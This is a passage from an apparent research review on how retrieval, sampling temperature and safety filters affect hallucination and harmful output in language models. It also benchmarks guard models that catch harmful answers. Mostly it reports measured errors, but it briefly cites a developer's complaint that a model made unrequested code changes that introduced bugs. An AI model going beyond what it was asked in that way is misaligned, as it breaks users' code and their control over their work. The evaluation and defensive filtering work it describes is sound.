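The gain also depends on what the model could already answer, as the theory predicts. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers* (2026) tests models on questions they can answer from memory and questions they can't. On the first group, every model scored between 98.5% and 99.5% without search, so retrieval could add almost nothing. On the second, accuracy without search was 19% to 39%, largely because the models often abstained. Search raised accuracy to 83% for GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast and to 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little or nothing. Even a perfect system would have scored below 100%, because some questions had faulty reference answers and others were impossible to answer, such as those that referred to "the article mentioned" without naming it.

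Such a ceiling may explain why *WildSEEK* (2026) found that search did not meaningfully improve factual accuracy in recent models. Scores on its factual questions ranged from about 0.85 to 0.92 across models and settings, and turning on search changed them by 0.006 for GPT-5.4 and 0.026 for Claude 4.6.

Search can even lower overall accuracy on tests that are not mainly about looking things up. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports this for BBQ, a test for social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. The effect differed between the chat product and the API, which developers use to connect their software to the model. On SafetyBench, the chat product was less accurate than the API without search, but with search it scored 84.4% and the API 80.6%. Developers who test search through the API may therefore get results that do not hold for people using the chat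 product.

### Scores that mix search with memory

A model that scores well with search may have been able to answer many of the questions without it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models without any search tools on four benchmarks meant for search agents. The models solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions, with an average of 38.9%, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, tools added only 5.8 to 9.0 percentage points for three of the models.

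Benchmarks vary greatly in how much of their material models have memorised. In *DeepStress* (2026), GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting answered 69% of questions from HotpotQA, a widely used set based on Wikipedia, without search. It answered only 2% on BrowseComp-Plus, whose answers are much harder to find. Retrieval therefore has less room to improve the score on HotpotQA, and a score with search can be interpreted only alongside one without it.

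*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has one test of facts recalled from memory and another of questions answered with search, but the two tests use different questions, so comparing a model's scores doesn't isolate the effect of search. GPT-5 scored 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% and 63.9%. GPT-5's 22-point gap and Gemini's gap of less than one point also reflect how hard each set of questions is. The same caution applies to the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led both tests in March 2026 with 78.93% from memory and 85.56% with search, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

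### Whether the documents contain enough to answer

The experiments so far compare retrieval with no retrieval, but a search that returns the answer is very different from one that returns only related material. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these two cases in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient for a question if the information in it supports some plausible answer. The definition does not mention the correct answer, so anyone can apply it without knowing that answer.

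*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the definition with the question of which famous laboratory housed Room 404, after which the "Page Not Found" error code is named. A passage placing the room at CERN is sufficient, while one explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page is highly relevant but insufficient. Context is also insufficient if it is contradictory or leaves an ambiguity unresolved. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

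To label thousands of cases, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. They prompted it to list the steps needed to reach an answer, work through them and then output a 1 or a 0. It was right on 93% of 115 cases labelled by hand. Checking whether the text contained the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer in advance, was right on 81%.

According to the labels, the context supplied in standard tests often lacks the information needed to answer the question. Context was sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, which has hand-picked supporting web pages, but for only about 44% in HotpotQA and 45% in MuSiQue, where each question combines two to four simpler ones. Extending the context from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made effectively no difference.

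Joren and colleagues then counted right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The clearest figures come from the 115 hand-labelled cases, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without, because they do not depend on the automatic labels.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
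| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Better search would help, since accuracy was far higher when the context was sufficient. It would not remove every error, because all five models gave some wrong answers even then. Missing information also affected the models differently. Claude gave 2 wrong answers in 63 cases with sufficient context and 19 in 52 without it, while GPT-4o gave 8 in each group. The ranking of the models means little, because with so few cases a single answer changes a percentage by nearly two points.

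#### Fewer abstentions once documents arrive

Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions when given no documents and on 52% with retrieval. GPT-4o's abstention rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. The 100% comes from FreshQA, where many answers change over time. Some of this drop is desirable, because a model should abstain less when it has the answer in its context. But insufficient documents may also lead models to answer. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma was wrong on 10.2% of questions with no context and on 66.1% with insufficient context. The comparison is not exact, because the second figure covers only questions for which retrieval returned insufficient context, and these may be harder.

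Retrieval helped Mistral 7B, a small open model, answer more questions correctly on both MuSiQue and HotpotQA, but it removed far more errors on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, the share of right answers rose by 22.2 points, from 6.6% to 28.8%, while abstentions fell by 18.0 points and wrong answers by only 4.2, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, right answers rose by 14.6 points and wrong answers fell by 16.2. A study that reported only accuracy would have counted both results as clear successes and missed this difference.

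On the three larger sets of questions, leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time despite insufficient context, so blocking every such answer would discard many correct ones. Some of these correct answers came from memory and others from a lucky guess between two options. Sometimes the documents supplied one missing fact in a chain, and the model supplied the others. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence and withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. This raised the proportion of correct answers among those given by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, though in some settings adding the label was no better than using confidence alone.

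Training a model to abstain worked badly. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on 2,000 examples, replacing the answers to 400 of them with "I don't know". Before fine-tuning, the model abstained on 11.8% of MuSiQue questions. The fine-tuned versions abstained on only 1.2% or 2.2%, depending on which answers had been replaced, and about 75% of their answers were wrong. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for current ones. Splitting results by what the documents contain remains useful because it separates search failures from generation failures.

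### The evidence from medicine

There are many studies of retrieval in medicine, but few can settle whether it makes answers safer. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care. It mapped their methods but did not attempt to pool their results, because the tasks and outcomes varied so much. In 140 of the studies, the systems were tested only offline, away from clinical work. Only 47 studies tested the search separately from the final answer, and only 41 tested whether answers were faithful to the retrieved documents. People assessed the output in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the assessors agreed.

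The medical part of *HalluHard* is more informative than most because it compares the same models with and without search. Its questions come from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. Search sharply reduced hallucination for both models, but nearly a third of Claude's claims still had a citation that was wrong or did not support them.

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, changed only the search method between tests. They used 250 questions from BioASQ, a set written by biomedical experts, and 40,181 passages derived from PubMed, an index of medical research. For each question, the system retrieved ten passages and GPT-4o mini wrote an answer at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-4o mini also scored the results from 0 to 1 on four measures. Contextual precision is the share of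 retrieved text that is relevant, and contextual recall is how much of the necessary evidence the search found. The other two are faithfulness and answer relevancy, which is how directly the answer addresses the question.

| Search method | Contextual precision | Contextual recall | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Embedding and keyword search | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
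| Embedding search with reranking | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Several rephrasings of the question | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
| Selection for varied passages | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 |
| No documents | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The more elaborate methods brought little benefit. Reranking improved precision but lost some recall, and its answers scored almost the same as those from plain embedding search. Searching with three rephrasings of each question, which was meant to find more evidence, found slightly less and brought in much more irrelevant text, perhaps because the original questions were already specific.

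#### Why the highest faithfulness score came from no documents

The faithfulness score was 0.978 without documents and no higher than 0.902 with them, but this difference does not show that retrieval made the model less reliable. The software calculates the score by checking the answer for claims that contradict the supplied documents. Without documents, there is nothing to contradict, so even an invented drug interaction passes. Bal and Puhan describe the 0.978 as an artefact for this reason.

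Bal and Puhan's prompt told the model to use only the retrieved documents and to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if those fell short. They used the same prompt in every condition, so the model without documents was instructed to refuse. Its answer relevancy score of 0.287 may partly reflect that instruction rather than a lack of medical knowledge. A fairer comparison would have let it answer from memory.

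None of the four measures tests whether an answer is medically correct, and the model that wrote the answers also graded them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about search methods than about whether retrieval reduces medical errors. Measuring that reduction requires judging answers written with and without retrieval against the same outside standard. Fan and colleagues did this by having their judge look for its own evidence, whether or not the model had used search.

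### Separating the failures

When a search finds nothing relevant, the model should abstain or search again. In Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled cases with insufficient context, the five models abstained 50% to 73% of the time. Searching again helps when the first result contains a clue. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* gives the example of a project whose documents contain only a server's ID. A second search can use that ID to find the server's specifications in another database.

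Models may be more likely to guess when they have partial information than when they have none. Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains just enough about obscure items to make a guess worthwhile. Retrieved passages that are on topic but lack the answer might lead a model to guess in the same way, which would fit the drop in abstention that Joren and colleagues saw.

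The evidence on misleading passages is mixed. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, found that longer contexts bring in irrelevant material that lowers performance, and they propose splitting the retrieved text into parts to reduce this effect. In a controlled test, however, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* found no steady decline as distracting passages were added. Accuracy was 62.5% with 5 distractors, 57.8% with 10, 60.9% with 15 and 57.8% with 20. The position of the passage with the answer made no significant difference either, so the "lost in the middle" effect did not appear. Similarly, when Bal and Puhan rephrased searches, contextual precision was 0.138 lower than with plain embedding search, but faithfulness was identical. Irrelevant text evidently harms some systems much more than others.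 Sometimes it is better not to search at all, and Mishra and colleagues list searching regardless of need among the weaknesses of simple retrieval systems.

Conflicting sources are a different problem because each passage may support a definite answer. Joren and colleagues classify a context as insufficient if it contradicts itself without resolving the matter, so the ideal response is to abstain or explain the disagreement. Little is known about how often deployed systems do this. Zhao and colleagues found few tests of how systems used in health care handle contradictions in realistic settings.

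A false or outdated source is harder to catch, because the documents can appear complete. Rashtchian and Juan discuss a question about how many food allergens US labels must declare. The answer has been nine since sesame was added in 2023. A page from before the change would count as sufficient context, though it supports the answer "eight". Joren and colleagues found that some apparent errors in their tests arose similarly, when a source differed from the reference answer. Neither a sufficiency check nor a faithfulness score can detect a false or outdated source.

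Finally, a model may have the correct passage and still depart from it. Leung and colleagues catalogued mix-ups and answers drawn from memory, but a model can also answer correctly and then add unsupported details. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage stating that workers completed the Eiffel Tower in 1889. Asked for the year, a system answered correctly but added that construction took 2 years, 2 months and 5 days and required 2.5 million rivets, neither of which was in the passage.

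Jia and colleagues trace such additions partly to training that rewards a system for matching the reference answer and barely penalises anything extra. They added a penalty based on signals inside the model that tend to differ between true and false statements. The share of answers containing unsupported claims was lower than with the strongest alternative by 10.7 points for Qwen3-8B, 5.6 for Llama 3 8B and 3.3 for Llama 2 13B. Every system compared received the same documents, so better search cannot explain the difference.

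A model that is more capable overall is not necessarily better at keeping its answers within a supplied document. On the FACTS leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory and 20 points higher when using search. But it scored 69.0% on the test of keeping to a supplied document, five points lower than the older model.

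## Experiments that vary the temperature

Companies that sell language models commonly advise a low temperature for factual work. Cohere's *Temperature*, a page in its developer manual, recommends values below 1 for tasks with a "correct" answer, such as answering questions or summarising. DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* recommends exactly 0 for coding and mathematics, but 1.0 for data analysis and 1.3 for conversation and translation. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs the API?* recommends 0 to make results repeatable. Most experiments have found that moving the temperature between 0 and 1 barely changes average accuracy. A setting of 0 makes output more repeatable, but it also makes some models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves.

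### Accuracy between 0 and 1

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, noted that prompting guides rarely cited evidence for their advice on temperature, and that OpenAI had raised its default from 0.7 for GPT-3.5 to 1.0 for GPT-4 without explaining why. They gave nine models 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, asking each question ten times at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Accuracy did not change significantly for any model. It also did not change significantly for GPT-3.5 on an exam of 1,000 questions (p = 0.403, meaning that differences at least this large would appear about 40% of the time if temperature had no effect). Above 1, GPT-3.5's text soon became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

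This result does not prove that temperature has no effect. Eight of the nine models answered only 100 questions, and the statistical test did not account for the use of the same questions at every temperature, which makes small differences harder to detect. The averages also hid large changes on individual questions. Results differed significantly between temperatures in two of the ten subjects, SAT mathematics and a logic section from the law-school admission test. Renze and Guven traced this to T = 0, where GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. Its average accuracy stayed about the same, much as in the two-token argument.

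*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) later measured the effect more precisely with newer models. It compared T = 0 with T = 1, question by question, on 1,094 questions, using four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. These models had plenty of room to improve. Qwen3.6-35B had complete recall on 16.0% of questions at T = 1 and 15.8% at T = 0.

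Weak models can be more sensitive to temperature. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models of about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on medical questions supplied with relevant text. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched a reference answer. Three models stayed within about 0.02 of their T = 0 scores. The fourth, Falcon-7B, dropped from 0.60 at T = 0 to 0.47 at T = 1 on one of the two question sets.

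### Temperatures above 1

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of temperatures. They ran 12 open models, with 1 billion to 71 billion parameters, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. They tested six abilities: causal reasoning, creative writing, learning from examples in the prompt, following instructions, translation and summarising.

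Instruction following hardly changed up to a temperature of 1, then fell abruptly at a point that depended on the model's size. The drop came between 1.0 and 1.3 for small models, 1.3 and 1.6 for medium ones, and 1.6 and 1.9 for large ones. Translation quality fell the most at high temperatures and was best close to zero. That fits poorly with DeepSeek's advice to translate at 1.3, although Li and colleagues did not test DeepSeek's models. The medium and large models did slightly better on causal reasoning at 1.3 than at lower temperatures.

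Li and colleagues also built a tool that predicts which ability a prompt requires and sets the temperature accordingly. On three language tests, it made no difference to the one large model they tried. It raised the smallest model's accuracy on one test from 19.6% to 50.0% by avoiding a bad temperature setting. But in that test the model had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so random guessing would also score about 50%.

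None of the six tests measured hallucination directly, and GPT-3.5 graded three of them. The experiments also excluded the least likely tokens from sampling, which probably reduced the effect of high temperatures. The experiments are good evidence that a very high temperature is harmful, especially for small models, but they give little reason to prefer a temperature of 0 to 0.7 or 1.

### Temperature when the answer should come from documents

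The largest experiment on temperature is also the most relevant to retrieval, because it tested whether models answer from the documents they are given. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, compared 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents. Because the database held the correct answers, software could mark the responses without a human or AI judge.

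Some questions required a fact from one document, and others required combining facts from several. Trap questions measured fabrication by asking about people or things that did not exist in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out.

Roig put the documents straight into the prompt, so search errors could not affect the results. The collections were 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens long, though only 11 models were tested at the longest length. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures: 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The study covered 90 configurations, each a combination of model, input length and hardware.

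| Type of question | T = 0 gave the best score | A higher temperature gave the best score |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 54 | 36 |
| Facts in one document | 42 | 48 |
| Facts combined from several documents | 51 | 39 |
| Trap questions (least fabrication) | 42 | 48 |

The last row is weak evidence for Roig's conclusion that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. A higher temperature did best in 48 of 90 configurations, which is barely over half, and that count compares T = 0 with the best of three other settings. If temperature had no effect, T = 0 would come first in about a quarter of configurations, or 22 or 23 of them. It came first in 42, while the other three settings averaged 16 each.

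That doesn't establish that T = 0 is better either. Eight runs at T = 0 produce nearly the same answers, so averaging them does little to reduce the effect of luck on particular questions. T = 0 is therefore more likely than the other settings to rank first or last by chance. The 90 configurations are also not independent, since many involve the same model.

Most of the differences were small, and their size matters more than the number of wins. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models was more than 72 points, from 97.4% for GLM 4.5 to 24.8% for Llama 3.2 1B. A few models were more sensitive to temperature, including Llama 3.1 405B, which varied by 7.9 points. Questions that combined several documents produced the largest swings, up to 11.9 points for GLM 4.6 at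 128,000 tokens.

Fabrication moved in different directions for different models. DeepSeek V3.1's rate at 32,000 tokens *rose* from 6.4% to 8.4% with temperature on Nvidia hardware. Llama 3.1 70B fabricated on 53.0% of trap questions at the setting that gave it the best accuracy and on 49.5% at the setting that minimised fabrication. This was the largest such improvement at that input length, and it left the model inventing answers about half the time. (A smaller temperature sweep on résumé rewriting, in *Grounded Optimization* (2026), found slightly fewer errors at higher settings but too much variation to support a conclusion.)

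#### Endless repetition at T = 0

Roig found a much clearer effect on repetition. Sometimes a model falls into a loop and generates text until it reaches the length limit, leaving the user without a usable answer. Roig counted every answer that hit the limit as a loop. These failures were rare with inputs of 32,000 tokens. With longer inputs, they became common in some models and were nearly always more common at lower temperatures.

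| Model and input length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

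GLM 4.7 had the most extreme ratio, with failures 48 times as common at T = 0 as at T = 1 (calculated from unrounded rates). The ratio is so high partly because the model almost never failed at T = 1, and the absolute difference was about 2.5 percentage points. That can still matter in a busy product. Roig estimates that a failure rate of 0.29%, which GLM 4.7 had at 128,000 tokens, would produce about 640 failed answers a month if 1,000 users each asked 10 questions a day.

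Greedy decoding makes such loops hard to escape. Once repeating a phrase becomes the most likely continuation, the model always repeats it, and each repetition can make the next one more likely. Random sampling occasionally picks a different token and breaks the pattern. Cohere's advice page also describes repetition as a sign that the temperature may be too low, and Google warns of the same looping problem in Gemini 3. Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise, and notes that penalizing repeated tokens might prevent loops without changing the temperature, though the experiment did not test this.

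#### Fabrication and the length of the input

Input length had a far larger effect than temperature. Across the 26 models tested at both lengths, average accuracy fell by 12.4 points when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The next table shows each model's fabrication rate on trap questions at its best temperature and hardware settings, so the figures are close to the lowest each model could achieve in this experiment.

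| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

With 32,000 tokens of input, even the best model invented answers to 1.19% of trap questions, and the median model did so for about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, every model exceeded 10%. Because the set of models tested differed between lengths, and GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at both shorter lengths, did not take the longest test, it is safer to compare each model with itself. Qwen3 Next's rate rose by only about 3 points between the shortest and longest inputs, while GLM 4.6 went from being one of the better models to inventing answers to most trap questions. Developers therefore cannot assume that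 a model will behave the same way when retrieval makes its prompt much longer.

A model's ability to find facts also did not reliably predict how often it fabricated them. When the fact was in a single document, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.5% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%, but on trap questions GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3.4% of the time and Llama 49.5%. The two would score almost the same on a retrieval test that contained only answerable questions.

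The study has important limits. Its sole author works for Kamiwaza AI, a software vendor, and designed the testing method. Nobody has reproduced the findings with a different method. The documents were in English and came from templates, so they may be tidier than a company's real files. Roig tested only open models, all from 2025 or earlier. The fabrication rates apply only to questions with no answer in the documents. If such questions made up 5% of a product's traffic, a 25% fabrication rate on them would affect 1.25% of all questions.

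### When the top-ranked answer is wrong

A low temperature should help least when the prompt points towards a false answer. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 fictional patient cases that doctors had checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Six models, including GPT-4o, responded to the cases under three conditions, giving 5,400 outputs. The researchers counted an output as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

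With default settings, the average hallucination rate was 66%. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered the average to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best-performing model, from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, probably because a lower temperature only makes the model follow its existing ranking of continuations more closely, whereas new instructions can change which continuation ranks first.

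These rates come from cases designed to mislead, so they are weak evidence of how often models invent details in ordinary medical use. They also count every elaboration equally. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object to this kind of measure because a clinician who acts on a made-up treatment protocol may do far more harm than one who relies on a made-up citation. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist.

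Raising the temperature is not a remedy either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took questions that models had confidently answered wrongly and drew ten new samples at a range of temperatures. Up to T = 0.5, between 82% and 86% of the samples repeated the same wrong name or other entity. At T = 0.7, Mistral repeated its error 68.4% of the time and Qwen 72.3%, and fewer than 7.1% of samples contained the right answer. The errors became less consistent at T = 1, but only because the text became incoherent. Because the experiment selected confident mistakes, it shows that sampling cannot fix errors of that type, but not how common they are.

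The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists low-temperature sampling among the causes of hallucination, on the grounds that it reinforces false associations learned in training. This can be true of a particular question, but it is too strong as a general rule, because a low temperature also reinforces correct associations and the experiments on average accuracy found little change in either direction.

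### Repeatability and accuracy

Renze and Guven still recommended T = 0 because it makes results easier to reproduce with no apparent loss of accuracy. Reproducibility is a good reason for a researcher rerunning an experiment or a developer tracking down a bug to use that setting, but it is not a reason to trust the answers.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee the same output every time on real servers, though Cohere's page says it does. Google's *Experiment with parameter values*, written for the older Gemini 1.5 models, called the output at this setting "mostly deterministic" and warned of small variations.

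Part of the explanation is that computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can slightly change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token. Servers usually process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can affect the order of the additions. The resulting differences in token scores are tiny and normally harmless. But if the two highest-ranked tokens are almost tied, they can swap places, which changes the text from which the model generates every later token.

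Changes to software and hardware can have the same effect. In Roig's tests at T = 0, Qwen3 235B fabricated on 24.0% of trap questions on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip. DeepSeek V3.1 had a much larger gap, from 6.4% on Nvidia hardware to 14.4% on AMD hardware. Roig suspects that the software running the model caused this gap, because the two versions were about two months apart. For most of the models Roig ran on both types of hardware, the rates differed by less than 3 percentage points.

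A developer can also make random sampling repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices, so there is no need for greedy decoding, which risks loops. Cohere offers a seed setting but warns that updates to a model may stop an old seed from reproducing its earlier output. Repeatability can also hinder some safeguards, since certain hallucination detectors, such as those in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), compare several different answers to the same question.

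### Toxic output and refusals

None of these experiments measured toxic output or whether models refuse harmful requests consistently. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' finding that models abruptly stop following instructions at high temperatures. Models could also stop following instructions to refuse, but that would need to be tested separately.

If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 1% of the time at T = 1, a single test would probably miss the problem, but someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. At T = 0, nearly all the attempts would produce the same answer, whether harmful or harmless. Lowering the temperature could therefore prevent a persistent user from getting a harmful answer to some prompts, but cause the model to give one nearly every time to others. Safety tests at T = 0 could also miss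 occasional failures in a product that runs at T = 1.

### What providers now allow

Developers can no longer set the temperature on some of the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that certain values return an error. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), these settings can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them, but a November entry in the notes says that text generated with a non-default value may lack Anthropic's watermark for AI-generated text.

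An unsupported temperature setting can cause an error or be ignored, depending on how the developer reaches the model. In the forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer who had switched to Claude Opus 4.7 reported that non-default temperatures now returned errors and asked how to replace T = 0 for near-deterministic output. When developers use the same model through OpenRouter, the setting is ignored.

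Google first advised developers to leave Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0. On July 21, 2026, TechDevNotes (2026), an independent log of changes to developer documentation, recorded that Google had deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k. Google now tells developers to remove all three settings when they move to Gemini 3.6 Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

*Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum, objects to the earlier advice, complaining that at a temperature of 1.0 the model made many unrequested changes to code, some of which introduced bugs. The post describes one person's experience without a controlled comparison, but Google's warning that lower values may impair reasoning does not address the complaint.

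Other companies still document the temperature setting. Cohere's instructions for predictable output cover both temperature and seed, and include an example that uses a model from May 2026. DeepSeek publishes recommended temperatures by task. Developers using the newer Claude and Gemini Flash models mostly can no longer choose between 0 and 1. Anyone who needs a record of what a system told its users has to save the answers, because the system may not generate the same ones again.

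## Benchmark tests of filters for toxic output

Developers who want to catch harmful answers before users see them need a filter, because retrieval isn't designed to stop harmful text and lowering the temperature can either increase or reduce it. In 2026 tests, the best filters caught about 95% of plainly harmful answers and flagged almost no plainly harmless ones. They made many more mistakes on harder text, and the ranking of filters changed from one dataset to the next.

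### From word lists to guard models

The simplest filters block any text that contains a word on a list. A list that includes "kill" flags a question about killing mosquitoes and misses a hateful sentence that contains no slur. Later filters learned from labelled examples and gave each text a score. The best known is Perspective, which a team at Google released in 2017, according to the technology news site OODA Loop. Jigsaw (2021), the Google unit that runs Perspective, announced that the tool was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

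Researchers also came to rely on Perspective to measure how toxic language models were. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, after which experiments that used its scores will be hard to repeat. OpenAI's free moderation service was still running when researchers tested it in 2026.

Most new filters are guard models, which became popular with Meta's Llama Guard in 2023. Unlike word lists, they can take context into account.

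### Building and scoring a guard

Developers usually build a guard by training an existing language model further on labelled conversations. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained their guard, LLaDA-Guard, on 40,000 examples from two public collections. They used equal numbers of safe requests, unsafe requests, requests with safe answers and requests with unsafe answers.

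For most guards, the score is the probability of the label "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard works differently. It hides some words of the answer and measures how well it can restore them, first on the assumption that the answer is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference:

s = log p(answer | request, unsafe) − log p(answer | request, safe)

A positive score means that the text is more likely under the label "unsafe" than under the other label. If the two labels are equally common, the probability that the answer is unsafe is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 2 corresponds to about 88%.

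Some test sets consist of labelled conversations. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) used an uncensored model to write answers to 1,000 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. The harmful requests fall into ten categories, including self-harm, privacy violations and cyberattacks. Each filter classifies every answer, and comparing its results with the labels gives its miss and false-alarm rates.

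Both rates depend on what the developer counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard's largest version missed 4.2% of harmful answers when Waibl and colleagues counted its middle label, "controversial", as harmful. It would have missed 11.2% if they had counted that label as safe.

### Error rates in 2026 comparisons

Waibl and colleagues tested 23 systems on answers. Some were guard models, and others were general-purpose models given a short prompt to judge whether the text was harmful.

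| System | Type | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General-purpose | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Guard | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard | Guard | 6.1% | 14.0% |
| WildGuard | Guard | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Guard | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI moderation service | Guard | 30.1% | 0.7% |
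| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard | 82.0% | 0.0% |

The top three filters did not differ significantly in how many harmful answers they caught. Speed is a better reason to choose among them, since Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per answer and GPT-5.2 took 1.12.

The zeros in the last column may understate the rate of false alarms. The test included only 300 harmless answers, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline cases, so the harmless answers were easy to recognise.

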